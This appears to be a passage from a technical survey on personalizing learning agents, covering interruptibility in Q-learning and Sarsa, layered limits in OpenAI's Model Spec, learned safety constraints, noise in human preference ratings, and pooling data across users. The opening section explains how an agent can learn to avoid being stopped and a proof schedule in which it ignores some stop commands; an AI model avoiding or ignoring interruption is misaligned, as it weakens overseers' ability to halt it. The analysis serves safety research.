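The difference between Q-learning and Sarsa matters when some people intervene more than others. Suppose that going outside earns nothing in itself but leads to a state where carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 for every supervisor. Sarsa values it at 0.81 if the supervisor stops the robot on 10% of trips, and at 0.36 if the supervisor stops it on 60%. If the alternative is worth 0.6, the Sarsa robot with the second supervisor will stop going outside, even though the task and its rewards are the same. If the robot learns from pooled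 data, one supervisor who intervenes often could make it less likely to go outside for everyone.

Sarsa is easy to repair. When someone interrupts the agent, the update can use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether the same is possible for policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. COACH, which trained a robot with praise, is a policy-search method, as are the usual methods for training chatbots.

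The proof requires θ to start below 1 and rise towards it, because an agent that always obeys may never explore what lies beyond the point where people stop it. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the agent ignores one stop in ten after 100 visits to a state, and one in a hundred after 10,000. But an emergency stop on a real machine has to work every time, so its designers would have to give up part of the guarantee or let the agent explore elsewhere, such as in a simulator.

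The result also assumes that the designers chose the right reward. If they didn't, a takeover may be evidence of what the person wants, and an agent that ignores it will keep making the same mistake.

### Personal chatbots within bounds

For language models, the best-known argument for limits comes from Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*. They accept that a personalized model can be more useful and give people more control over it. But it can also reinforce a user's biases, encourage dependence and help people who want to cause harm. They therefore propose three tiers, in which governments set restrictions for everyone, model providers add their own rules, and users adjust whatever is left.

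The argument holds even if the personal model is accurate. A perfect model of someone who wants help harassing a neighbour would rate that help highly, and more data from the same user wouldn't change the rating, because the data doesn't include the neighbour's interests.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a current example of this approach. The October 2026 version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their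 applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

OpenAI's Model Spec assigns each rule a level of authority. Root-level rules come only from the Spec, and users and developers cannot override them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that users can explicitly override user-level principles, while guidelines are weak defaults that can give way without an explicit request. The October 2025 version already made the same distinction between firm rules and adjustable defaults (OpenAI, 2025). A new part of the Spec covers how models should use memories and past conversations to understand what someone wants. A chatbot may therefore learn that a user likes blunt answers, but it may not expose another person's private information, however many conversations it has had with the user.

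The new version also limits how far a model should trust feedback within those boundaries. It warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but the user still decides whether to send it.

These limits are fixed for users, but OpenAI can change them. Mowshowitz notes that the October revision moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can now override it. The practical effect may be small. Still, a company sets these limits, while Kirk and colleagues would have governments set the outermost ones. The Spec also works by guiding training, so a model may still break a rule, whereas a shield blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent has learned.

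### When one limit does not fit everyone

One objection to a uniform limit is that it will protect some people too little and burden others too much, because they need different amounts of protection. In the collision example, the minimum warning of 2.75 seconds assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs 3.75 seconds of warning, and with only 2.75 would hit the stopped vehicle at about 48 km/h, having barely begun to brake. A driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds needs only 2.05 seconds and gets every alarm 0.7 seconds sooner than necessary. The comfort layer could give the slower driver more time, but only if that driver's feedback showed a preference for earlier alarms, and people who react slowly don't necessarily like early alarms.

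One reply is to fix the rule but let the number vary by driver. The system could measure each driver's reactions and use the larger of 1.5 seconds and the driver's own time, which would raise the slow driver's minimum to 3.75 seconds. The limit could tighten for an individual but never loosen. This doesn't help the fast driver, but the asymmetry is reasonable because overestimating a reaction time causes annoyance, while underestimating it can cause a crash. Reaction times also vary within a person. Someone who usually reacts in 0.8 seconds may take twice as long when tired, so the system should use the driver's slower reactions rather than the average.

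Limits are harder to set when people disagree about what is safe. Gu and colleagues warn that people may misstate safety signals, by mistake or on purpose, and that a robot may have to balance the values of several people. In July 2026, Kazantzidis and colleagues proposed a way to learn from human judgements what counts as safe, while giving safety priority over other preferences.

They tested it with real people and a simulated car. Their system first learned a simulator from 600 recorded drives. A person then drove in that simulator for about five minutes, deliberately including some unsafe driving, and judged 500 pairs of short clips from those drives. For each pair, the person said whether each clip was safe, and chose a favourite only if both were. The answers became target probabilities for a reward model:

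| Answer | Target probability of preferring the first clip |
|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe, and the first is better | 0.75 |
| Both are unsafe, or both are safe and equally good | 0.5 |

Under the noisy-choice model, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference corresponds to a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart. Safety can therefore count for more than ordinary preferences, whose influence is limited. But this priority is part of a learned reward, not a hard limit, so the car can still leave the road if the model evaluates a situation incorrectly.

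In ten test drives, the car trained this way slowed for bends and almost never touched the grass. It stayed off the grass significantly better than cars trained on preferences alone, but covered less of the track than the best of them. Asking about safety added less than a second to each question.

A second person judged the same clips to test how much the result depended on who gave the answers. When both people answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs that involved unsafe driving, compared with 23% of the pairs in which both clips were safe. The 2% probably understates how much people differ about safety, because both could skip unclear pairs, and many of the skipped or disputed clips were borderline cases. The second person tended to treat driving at the very edge of the road as safe, and the car trained on those answers went near the edge slightly more often. The comparison shows that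 people can differ about what is safe, but two people judging a racing game are too few to show how much the wider population differs.

The method tolerates differences in taste better than mistakes about safety. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips. When they corrupted answers about unsafe driving, the method held up somewhat at rates up to 10% but broke down after 15%. A tired or careless user could plausibly make that many mistakes, so a safety limit learned from one person's answers would still need a fixed minimum.

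Letting people choose which dangers matter most to them can also have unexpected results, because less protection from one danger can mean less protection from another. In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues reduced the weight on avoiding collisions with cars. The car then hit more potholes as well, because the collisions pushed it into them.

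## How much of the variation is real, and how much is chance

The two people who judged clips of the racing game sometimes disagreed about which of two safe clips was better. They may have liked different driving styles, or they may both have been guessing on close calls. Showing them the same clips again would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Differences between people are worth learning if each person repeats their own answers. But if people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, a personal model mostly learns random variation, and it is better to pool everyone's answers.

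### Splitting the variance

Suppose four people rate the comfort of the same room, at the same temperature, from 1 to 10 on three different days.

| Occupant | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Chloe | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Dev | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The averages suggest that Ana and Chloe like the room more than Ben and Dev do. The within-person variance is the mean of the last column, 2.5. The four averages have a variance of 1.33, but some of that is noise too, because an average of three ratings still carries a third of the within-person variance. The estimate of the between-person variance is therefore

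1.33 − 2.5/3 = 0.50

A single rating has a total variance of 3.0, of which stable differences between people contribute only 17%. This share is the *test-retest reliability*, the correlation to expect between ratings from two different days. If B is the between-person variance and W the within-person variance, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

B / (B + W/k)

With three ratings from each person, an estimated 37.5% of the variance in people's average ratings comes from real differences between them, and the rest is chance. Raising that share to 80% would take 20 ratings from each person. The estimate of 0.50 for the variance between people is itself uncertain, because four people with identical tastes would produce averages at least this far apart about a quarter of the time.

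Stable differences between people call for a personal policy only when people rank the options differently. Someone who scores every thermostat setting two points higher than other people do can be given the same setting as everyone else. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) separates differences in how people use the scale from differences in which systems they prefer, using ratings that three annotators gave to eight systems on the same 290 items. The annotators' average scores ranged from 2.86 to 4.35, so they used the scale very differently. They also favoured different systems, by much more than chance would produce, but that effect was small. The published figures imply that it had a variance of about 0.07, compared with 0.64 for everything the analysis left unexplained. Each annotator rated each output only once, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 0.64 was carelessness and how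 much was real opinion about particular outputs.

Researchers without repeated ratings can still check whether a person differs consistently from others. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) split each person's ratings of emotional scenarios into two random halves and measured how the person departed from the consensus in each half. These departures correlated at 0.66 between the halves, compared with about zero after the researchers shuffled the raters' identities. This is good evidence of real differences between people, but random halves mix early and late answers, so the test can't show whether those differences would last until next month.

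### Asking people twice

Some of the first measurements came from research on recommender systems. When people re-rated films in a 2009 experiment, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between their ratings of the same film was between 0.56 and 0.82 points. Each gap includes the noise of both ratings, so these figures imply a within-person variance of roughly 0.16 to 0.33.

This noise can change which system looks best. In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (2017), people rated film trailers five times, and the researchers scored three recommenders against each round. One recommender could come out either best or worst, although the people and the trailers were the same. Asking people to repeat their ratings reduces the noise only up to a point. In *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017), people repeatedly rated five photographs mixed in with others. Their ratings became significantly more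 variable in the fifth round, probably because they were tired. The 20 ratings needed in the room example would have to be spread over a long time, during which people's tastes might change.

People are also inconsistent when they choose between chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. In some of the remaining comparisons, they may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

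Self-agreement limits how well any personal model can do. Ignoring ties, someone who picks the answer they really prefer with probability p will agree with themselves with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8. Even a perfect model of these users' preferences would therefore predict at most about 80% of their choices, and fewer if some comparisons were clearer than others. Ten people are too few to estimate this limit precisely, but the calculation shows why a personal reward model shouldn't be expected to reach 100% accuracy.

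How consistently annotators repeat their own judgements varies a lot between tasks. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in text, and their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts averaged 0.51 and non-experts 0.39. Agreement between different annotators was about 0.32. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found much steadier judgements when annotators rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale. When they repeated the task after a long delay, with the texts in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original. Different annotators agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning (0.33, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect), so much of their disagreement was probably real rather than chance.

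A changed answer can be a correction. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) repeated its ratings after six months. Most changes were to a neighbouring score, and in several of the examples it shows, the rater seems to have lowered a score after noticing a mistake in the image, such as a cane where none was appropriate. In those cases the second rating was better, and averaging it with the first would have partly undone the correction.

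*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that when two annotators scored 250 texts again, their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own old ones (0.58 and 0.42). They may have converged on a shared idea of what counts as subjective. But the texts seem to have been chosen partly by how far apart the first scores were, and large disagreements tend to shrink on a second try even if nobody has changed their mind.

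### Ratings with no preference behind them

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may rate chatbot replies even when they have no preference, which is a more basic problem than noisy ratings. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, a dataset of real users' chatbot conversations, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 20% of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

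The researchers then classified 44 cases in which someone had given an identical exchange very different scores. They attributed 57% of these cases to people having no preference at all. In another 32%, people seem to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases. The researchers also classified cases partly by their content, so they were almost certain to find that people have no real preferences about greetings.

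Ratings also depend on how a request is worded. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, when the same person rated a pair of equivalent requests, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of pairs. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and a score of 0 to a reworded version.

These inconsistencies may not average out in a large dataset, because they do not appear to be symmetrical. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a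 better reward model.

Their argument is a problem for advocates of personalization such as Gârbacea, who wants developers to treat disagreement between annotators as signal rather than noise. That is sound for disagreements that persist when people answer the same question again, but most preference datasets contain too few repeated questions to identify them. Even a persistent disagreement may come from the wording of the question. If one person always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another as "comforting", both will answer consistently while judging different things. A clearer question might then remove the disagreement without personal models.

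### Whether a walking app had adapted to anyone

A learning agent adds its own randomness because it explores. HeartSteps, an app that prompts people to be active, used a form of Thompson sampling that learned separately for each user. Gazi and colleagues explain that each agent started from estimates based on the first round of the project, in which the app had sent suggestions at random. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 90 days of data from 91 real users with stage 1 hypertension to find out whether the app had adapted to them.

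Five times a day, the app either sent a walking suggestion or stayed silent. The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the next half hour. In each situation, the agent made a forecast of how much a suggestion would help:

forecast = (estimated benefit − allowance for burden) / uncertainty

The app was more likely to send a suggestion when the forecast was higher, with the probability kept between 20% and 80%. Graphs of the forecasts for two users appear to show the app adapting to the individual user. One user's forecast stayed above zero for almost the whole period. The other's was consistently lower when their step count at that time of day had been unusually variable over the past week.

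But successive forecasts use almost the same data, so a lucky start can look like a steady trend. If the first few suggestions happen to come just before busy half-hours, the forecast rises and may stay high for weeks. Ghosh and colleagues therefore asked how often such patterns would appear if there were nothing to learn.

They scored each user by the share of forecasts above zero, and counted the app as apparently personalized for that user if the share was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Of the 63 users with enough usable data, 18 qualified. The team then fitted a model to each user's data:

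reward = α·g(state) + A·β·f(state) + error

Here A is 1 if the app sent a suggestion and 0 if it didn't, g and f are lists of facts about the situation, and the weights β determine how much a suggestion helps. The team simulated a world in which suggestions have no advantage by setting β to zero while keeping each user's real situations and the model's leftover errors. They then reran the learning algorithm from the start 500 times for each user, with new random choices each time, so any personalization in these reruns arose by chance.

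For the second pattern, the team removed the influence of only one fact at a time, such as location, and counted the users whose forecasts still seemed to depend on that fact.

| Apparent pattern | Users in the trial | Comparison with 500 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions consistently help or consistently don't | 18 of 63 | About 20% of reruns were more extreme |
| Suggestions consistently help | 17 of 63 | No rerun had as many |
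| Benefit depends on how variable the user's steps are | 39 of 60 | No rerun had as many |
| Benefit depends on being at home or work | 7 of 12 | No rerun had as many |
| Benefit depends on use of the app | 4 of 43 | Reruns had more |

The total of 18 users is therefore no evidence of personalization, since chance alone could easily produce it. But suggestions looked consistently helpful for 17 of these users, more than in any rerun, and consistently unhelpful for only one, fewer than in any rerun. The allowance for burden is a likely reason for this split, because it pushes the forecast below zero when suggestions do nothing.

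Ghosh and colleagues also compared each of the 18 users with that user's own reruns. For 13 of them, the reruns almost never produced a pattern as extreme as the real one, so the app had probably learned something. The other five users' patterns could easily have been chance. The user whose forecasts stayed positive had a score of 1, which none of the 500 reruns matched.

Step variability and location held up as useful information for the agent, but app use did not, although the designers had expected it to matter. Individual graphs can be misleading. One user's forecasts seemed to depend on step variability, so the team randomly picked two of that user's reruns, in which any such dependence had been removed. One of them still showed a pattern strong enough to count as personalized.

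The method measures only the chance variation from the algorithm's random choices and treats the 91 users as given, so it can't predict how many people in a new group the app would adapt to. It assumes that the fitted model is correct and that users' responses to suggestions don't drift over 90 days. The reruns also keep most of each user's situations fixed, although a suggestion may well affect where someone goes or how much they use the app. The team presents the analysis as exploratory.

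A more important limit for choosing between pooled and personal models is that the reruns compare the app with a world in which suggestions help nobody, but not with one in which they help everyone equally. Seventeen users for whom suggestions nearly always helped could all be showing the same effect, which a pooled policy might have learned sooner. Similarly, most of the users whose forecasts depended on step variability showed more benefit when their steps were less variable. This is good evidence that the app adjusted to circumstances, but weak evidence that different people needed different policies. Setting β to the group's average instead of zero in the reruns would directly test whether they did.

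### Trying someone else's model

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, made a comparison of this kind for chatbot preferences in November. Their reward model gives user u the score

rᵤ(x, y) = (w + δᵤ) · φ(x, y)

for answer y to prompt x. The functions φ and the weights w are the same for everyone, and δᵤ is the user's personal deviation. Setting every δᵤ to zero turns the model into a pooled one, and any loss of accuracy measures what the personal part contributed.

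Removing the personal part of the model changed accuracy on Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's choices, by 0.07 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The 200 users in the test had a median of 225 comparisons each, and restricting the analysis to those with the most data made no difference. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a model fitted to a randomly chosen other user predicted a person's choices about as well as the person's own model did.

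To check that the method could detect personal preferences, the researchers simulated users with conflicting tastes. A simulated user's own model was 40 percentage points more accurate for them than another user's model. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore have detected strong differences of this kind among the real users. It could still have missed weaker differences, or ones that the underlying language model doesn't represent in a simple way. Cai and colleagues found a half-point gain on PRISM with an older reward model, which would be compatible with a weak effect.

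Eldagla and colleagues also found that an earlier success was partly due to a formatting error. The released code for LoRe, a method that gives each user personal weights, stored preferred answers as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer by its brackets. Correcting the error lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than that of the general reward model it started from.

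Anyone who claims that a system has adapted to a person should therefore report how the same algorithm behaves when there is nothing personal to learn, and how well a shared model or another user's model would have done. To show that the adaptation helps, they also need a comparison with people who receive the unadapted version, or judgements from the users themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 real users compared answers that drew on their personal memories with answers that didn't. When the chatbot had ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalized answer 39% of the time and the other answer 42% of the time. When it was instructed to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. Automatic evaluators chose the personalized answers much more often than the users did, so a developer who relied on the evaluators would have overestimated the benefit.

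## How variability changes the speed of learning

Even when differences between people are real, an agent needs time to learn them. The time it needs depends on how fast each person changes and how much people differ from one another.

### Following a preference that moves

Suppose a thermostat asks its occupant once a day what temperature they would like. The occupant's true preference is z, and their answer y misses it by random noise with variance s². Each night the preference itself shifts by a random amount with variance q. The thermostat keeps an estimate w and moves it part of the way towards each answer:

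w ← w + a·(y − w)

The step size a plays the same role as the learning rate in Q-learning. To find out how accurate the estimate will be in the long run, follow the error e = z − w through one day. The update removes a fraction a of the error but lets in the same fraction of the noise, and then the preference shifts:

new error = (1 − a)·e − a·noise + shift

These three parts are independent, so their variances add. In the long run the variance of the error, V, is the same from one day to the next, so

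V = (1 − a)²·V + a²s² + q

V = (a²s² + q) / (a(2 − a))

In this example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, so s² = 1. A steady occupant's preference shifts by about 0.1 degrees a night (q = 0.01), and a changeable occupant's shifts by about 0.5 degrees (q = 0.25).

| Step size a | V for the steady occupant | V for the changeable occupant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
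| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.25 |

These are squared errors, so 0.11 means the thermostat is typically off by a third of a degree, and 1.37 means 1.2 degrees. A step size of 0.1 is about three times as good as 0.5 for the steady occupant, but for the changeable occupant it is worse than a step size of 1, which uses only yesterday's answer.

No single step size is best for both occupants. A value of 0.3 is a fair compromise. It works as well as 0.5 for the changeable occupant, but it still nearly doubles the steady occupant's error.

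Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, use the same model of noise and drift and give a formula for the best step size when s² = 1:

a* = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

This gives about 0.095 for the steady occupant and 0.39 for the changeable one. Even the best step size leaves an error of 0.64 for the changeable occupant. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) makes the general point that tuning the step size cannot make the combined error from noise and drift arbitrarily small.

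The step size also determines how quickly the thermostat recovers from a bad first guess. Removing 90% of the initial error takes 22 days with a step size of 0.1 and four days with 0.5. The 2021 paper therefore recommends starting with large steps and gradually reducing them to the best constant value.

Drift in one direction is harder to follow than random drift. Suppose the preference rises by 0.1 degrees every day as winter sets in. The estimate then trails it by 0.1/a, which is 1 degree with a step size of 0.1 and 0.2 degrees with a step size of 0.5. Adding the noise gives total errors of 1.05 and 0.37 degrees. The preference moves as much each day as the steady occupant's, but now the larger step size is better. *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (2020) shows that the penalty for one-directional drift grows with the inverse square of a small step size, while the penalty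 for random drift grows only with the inverse. People who are getting better at using a device, such as new exoskeleton wearers, drift in one direction, so an agent that averages over a long history will keep underestimating their skill.

### Learning how fast to learn

The obvious remedy is to estimate a step size for each person. This is difficult because noise and drift both make a person's answers vary, but the learner should take smaller steps when there is more noise and larger steps when there is more drift. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* explains that a learner must determine which of the two caused a surprising observation.

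The thermostat can do this by comparing answers given at different times. The difference between two answers given k days apart has a variance of 2s² + kq. At one day apart, the variance is 2.01 for the steady occupant and 2.25 for the changeable one, which are almost indistinguishable. At 30 days apart, the variances are 2.3 and 9.5. The thermostat would therefore need a month or more of answers to tell with any confidence which kind of occupant it has.

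Degris and colleagues studied algorithms that adjust the step size as they learn. RMSProp, a standard method for training neural networks, shrinks its steps when errors grow, which is the wrong response if they grew because the target is moving faster. An older method, IDBD, enlarges its steps when successive errors point in the same direction and shrinks them when the errors alternate. In simulation, it followed the best step size closely, but the rate of drift stayed constant for 50,000 observations at a time. An occupant who voted ten times a day would need nearly 14 years to supply that many. IDBD also has its own setting, whose best value changed by five orders of magnitude when the researchers rescaled the problem.

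Another option is to run several learners with different step sizes and combine their estimates. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) proves that the combined estimate does almost as well as the best learner, with a penalty that grows only logarithmically with the number of learners. The method needs extra unbiased observations of the current target to judge the learners, which would mean asking a person more questions.

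Khodadadian also covers noise that persists from one observation to the next, as when an occupant has a cold for several days. Averaging removes less of this noise because consecutive answers share some of the same error. If the noise on consecutive days has a correlation of 0.5, the worst-case error bound is about twice as high as for independent noise. A matching lower bound shows that, over a range of drift rates, no method can avoid this dependence on persistence, even one that uses future observations. The theory measures change by the sum of squared daily shifts, so a sudden change raises the error bound more than a gradual one of the same total size. A change of 3 degrees in one night counts as 9, while the same change spread evenly over 30 nights counts as 0.3.

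Some of a person's preferences can also drift while others stay stable. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in records of real users' online activity. In 77% of them, the user kept returning to the same category, and in 13% their interest faded. These figures probably overstate how stable people are, since the analysis covered only sustained interests, and engagement is an imperfect measure of preference. But they suggest that an agent that forgot everything at the same rate would discard a lot of useful information.

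Degris and colleagues tested this kind of mixture in a simulated problem with 20 weights, of which 15 never changed and 5 occasionally flipped sign. IDBD learned a separate step size for each weight and did about as well as a learner that knew in advance which weights never changed. RMSProp and a related method, Adam, gave every weight essentially the same step size and did much worse.

Forgetting also works only if the agent keeps exploring. *PREFER* (2026) tested a system that summarizes reviews around a user's interests, using a simulated user whose interest shifted from one aspect of a product to another. The system adapted with a lag, and it recovered better when it chose some of its evidence at random. *PEARL* (2026) found a similar benefit when simulated preferences changed quickly and then settled. Its learner explored during the change and, once preferences had settled, overtook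 a learner that always chose the option that looked best, finishing 3.6 points ahead. The paper excludes endless drift as unrealistic, on the grounds that preferences usually stabilize after a transition. If so, an agent should take large steps during the transition and smaller ones afterwards, and the thermostat model, in which preferences drift forever, is too pessimistic about the long run.

### A household without a routine

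A person's behaviour can also be irregular without any lasting change in their preferences. *adaPARL* (Taherisadr, Stavroulakis and Elmalaki, 2023) simulated three occupants of a house with a learning thermostat. One repeated nearly the same routine every week, one had a moderately regular routine, and one followed no particular daily or weekly pattern. The agent could tell whether the occupant was asleep, relaxing, doing housework or out. It used Q-learning to choose a temperature for each activity, and its reward came from a standard formula for thermal comfort.

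With the moderately regular occupant, the agent began to settle on suitable temperatures after about 350 simulated hours, or 15 days. It learned more slowly with the irregular occupant than with the regular one. The researchers judged the speed of learning by the mutual information between activities and temperatures, which measures how well someone could infer one from the other. They also used it to measure lost privacy.

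The 350 hours depend on the agent's exploration schedule as well as on the occupant. The agent first chose 90% of its temperatures at random, then cut that share by about 1% of its current value with every update, down to a minimum of 10%. This takes about 220 updates however regular the occupant is. With a faster schedule, the agent might have settled sooner, though perhaps on worse temperatures.

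It is also unclear why an irregular routine should slow this agent down. The agent observes the current activity and gives almost no weight to future rewards, so it does not need to predict what the occupant will do next. One possible reason is that it updates its table only when the house reaches the chosen temperature. An occupant who has switched from housework to resting by then may be uncomfortable at a temperature that suited the housework. If this is the cause, a faster heating system or better records of when each activity began would help more than a different learning rate. Mutual information also depends on how people divide their time between activities, so it is an imperfect way to compare learning speed across occupants.

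### Borrowing data from other people

An agent can learn faster by also using other users' data, as long as it doesn't rely on that data too much. In the earlier toothbrushing example, an estimate of a reminder's effect from 140 sessions of one user's data is typically off by 6.8 seconds, while the average effect across all users is typically off by 5 seconds for an individual. Combining the two estimates, weighted by their reliability, reduces the typical error to 4 seconds. But the right weights depend on how much people differ, which the agent usually doesn't know in advance.

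*IntelligentPooling*, the method Tomkins and colleagues developed for the HeartSteps walking app, estimates this from the data. It predicts the reward from facts about the situation and the action, and gives user i the weights

wᵢ = w_pop + uᵢ

where w_pop is the same for everyone and uᵢ is the user's personal deviation. The variance of the personal deviations, σᵤ², controls the amount of pooling. If it is close to zero, everyone gets the population weights. If it is very large, each user's weights come almost entirely from their own data.

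Tomkins and colleagues illustrate this with two users and a single weight. Before it sees any data, the model assumes that w_pop has mean 0 and variance σ_w². Define

γ = σ_w² / (σ_w² + σᵤ²)

δ = σ_ε² / σ_w²

where σ_ε² is the variance of the noise in the rewards. γ is the correlation that the model expects between the two users' weights, so a value near 1 means that it expects them to respond alike. The estimate for user 1 is then

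w₁ = { [δγ + (1 − γ²)·C₂]·Y₁ + δγ²·Y₂ } / { (1 − γ²)·C₁C₂ + δγ·(C₁ + C₂) + (δγ)² }

In the simplest case, C is the number of suggestions a user has received, and Y is the total change in activity that followed. Suppose user 1 has received five suggestions and activity rose by an average of one unit after each, so C₁ = 5 and Y₁ = 5. User 2 has received 50, and activity fell by an average of one unit after each, so C₂ = 50 and Y₂ = −50. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the top of the fraction is 10.4 × 5 − 0.81 × 50 = 11.5 and the bottom is 97.81, so the estimate for user 1 is 0.12.

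| Method | Estimate for user 1 | Estimate for user 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Partial pooling, γ = 0.9 | 0.12 | −0.90 |
| Partial pooling, γ = 0.1 | 0.98 | −1.00 |
| Separate averages | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Full pooling would lead the app to withhold suggestions from user 1, even though suggestions have helped that user so far, because user 2 supplied ten times as much data. The choice of γ matters much more for user 1, since user 2's 50 observations determine that user's estimate almost regardless of γ. A wrong assumption about how much people differ therefore affects new users most.

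The method chooses the variances that make all the observed rewards most probable, a technique called *empirical Bayes*. In this example, with the other variances held fixed, the data are about six times as probable with γ = 0.1 as with γ = 0.9, because the users responded in opposite ways. This is only moderate evidence from two people.

Tomkins and colleagues tested the method on simulated users built from the records of 41 real participants in the first round of HeartSteps. They ran 50 simulated trials, each with 32 users who joined gradually and stayed for ten weeks. In one version, the users belonged to two hidden groups. A longer walking suggestion was the right choice in 75% of situations for one group and 25% for the other, and a brief anti-sedentary message was right the rest of the time.

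| Method | Walking suggestions to the 75% group | Walking suggestions to the 25% group |
|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | 49% | 46% |
| Separate learning | 65% | 49% |
| Gang of Bandits | 57% | 35% |
| *IntelligentPooling* | 59% | 36% |

Full pooling hardly distinguished the groups. Separate learning did better, but it still sent the second group about twice as many suggestions as it should have. Gang of Bandits, an existing method, did almost as well as *IntelligentPooling*, but it needs a map of which users resemble each other. The researchers had to supply this map by adding errors to the simulation's true settings.

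In an earlier paper, *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data* (2020), IntelligentPooling had 26% lower regret than the state of the art, averaged across all the simulated populations. Full pooling did very well when all users responded alike. Separate learning came close to full pooling only in the population whose members differed most, which suggests that ten weeks is a short time to learn about one person from scratch.

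Learning separately for each user can work better than pooling data when each user supplies more informative data. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) simulated three users with different preferences and a system that routes their requests to language models. Keeping a separate model for each user cost less than pooling while still meeting the required level of satisfaction. The learners in that simulation received the outcomes of choices they hadn't made, whereas a walking app that sends a suggestion can never record what the person would have done without it.

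### Ten walkers and a shared decline

The pilot of *IntelligentPooling*, which had ten participants, shows how little personal data a real app may collect. Each participant received an average of 0.2 suggestions a day, or about 18 over 90 days. Because there were so few observations, the designers let only two of the weights differ between users, one for a user's general activity level and one for the overall effect of a suggestion. The agent also learned from ten people who had joined the trial earlier, although those ten had supplied only 107 observations when the first pilot participant started.

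When Tomkins and colleagues reanalysed the data with each method, the estimates from separate learning barely moved from their starting values, while those from the two pooled methods moved further. This is weak evidence of faster learning, because an estimate can move a long way in the wrong direction. The partially pooled estimates varied less between users than the separate ones and were much less uncertain. Suggestions seemed to help one participant in a situation where there was little sign that they helped another, so a fully pooled policy might have sent the second participant too many.

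Participants also took more steps in the half hour after a suggestion than when the app sent none. The average logarithm of their step counts was 4.47 compared with 3.65, or roughly twice as many steps. But the app was more likely to send suggestions when it predicted they would work, so some of this difference may come from the timing. The researchers present the pilot as a test of feasibility, and nobody in it was randomly assigned to a different learning method.

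Pooling can also help with drift, if people change in similar ways. Tomkins and colleagues extended their model to

wᵢₖ = w_pop + uᵢ + vₖ

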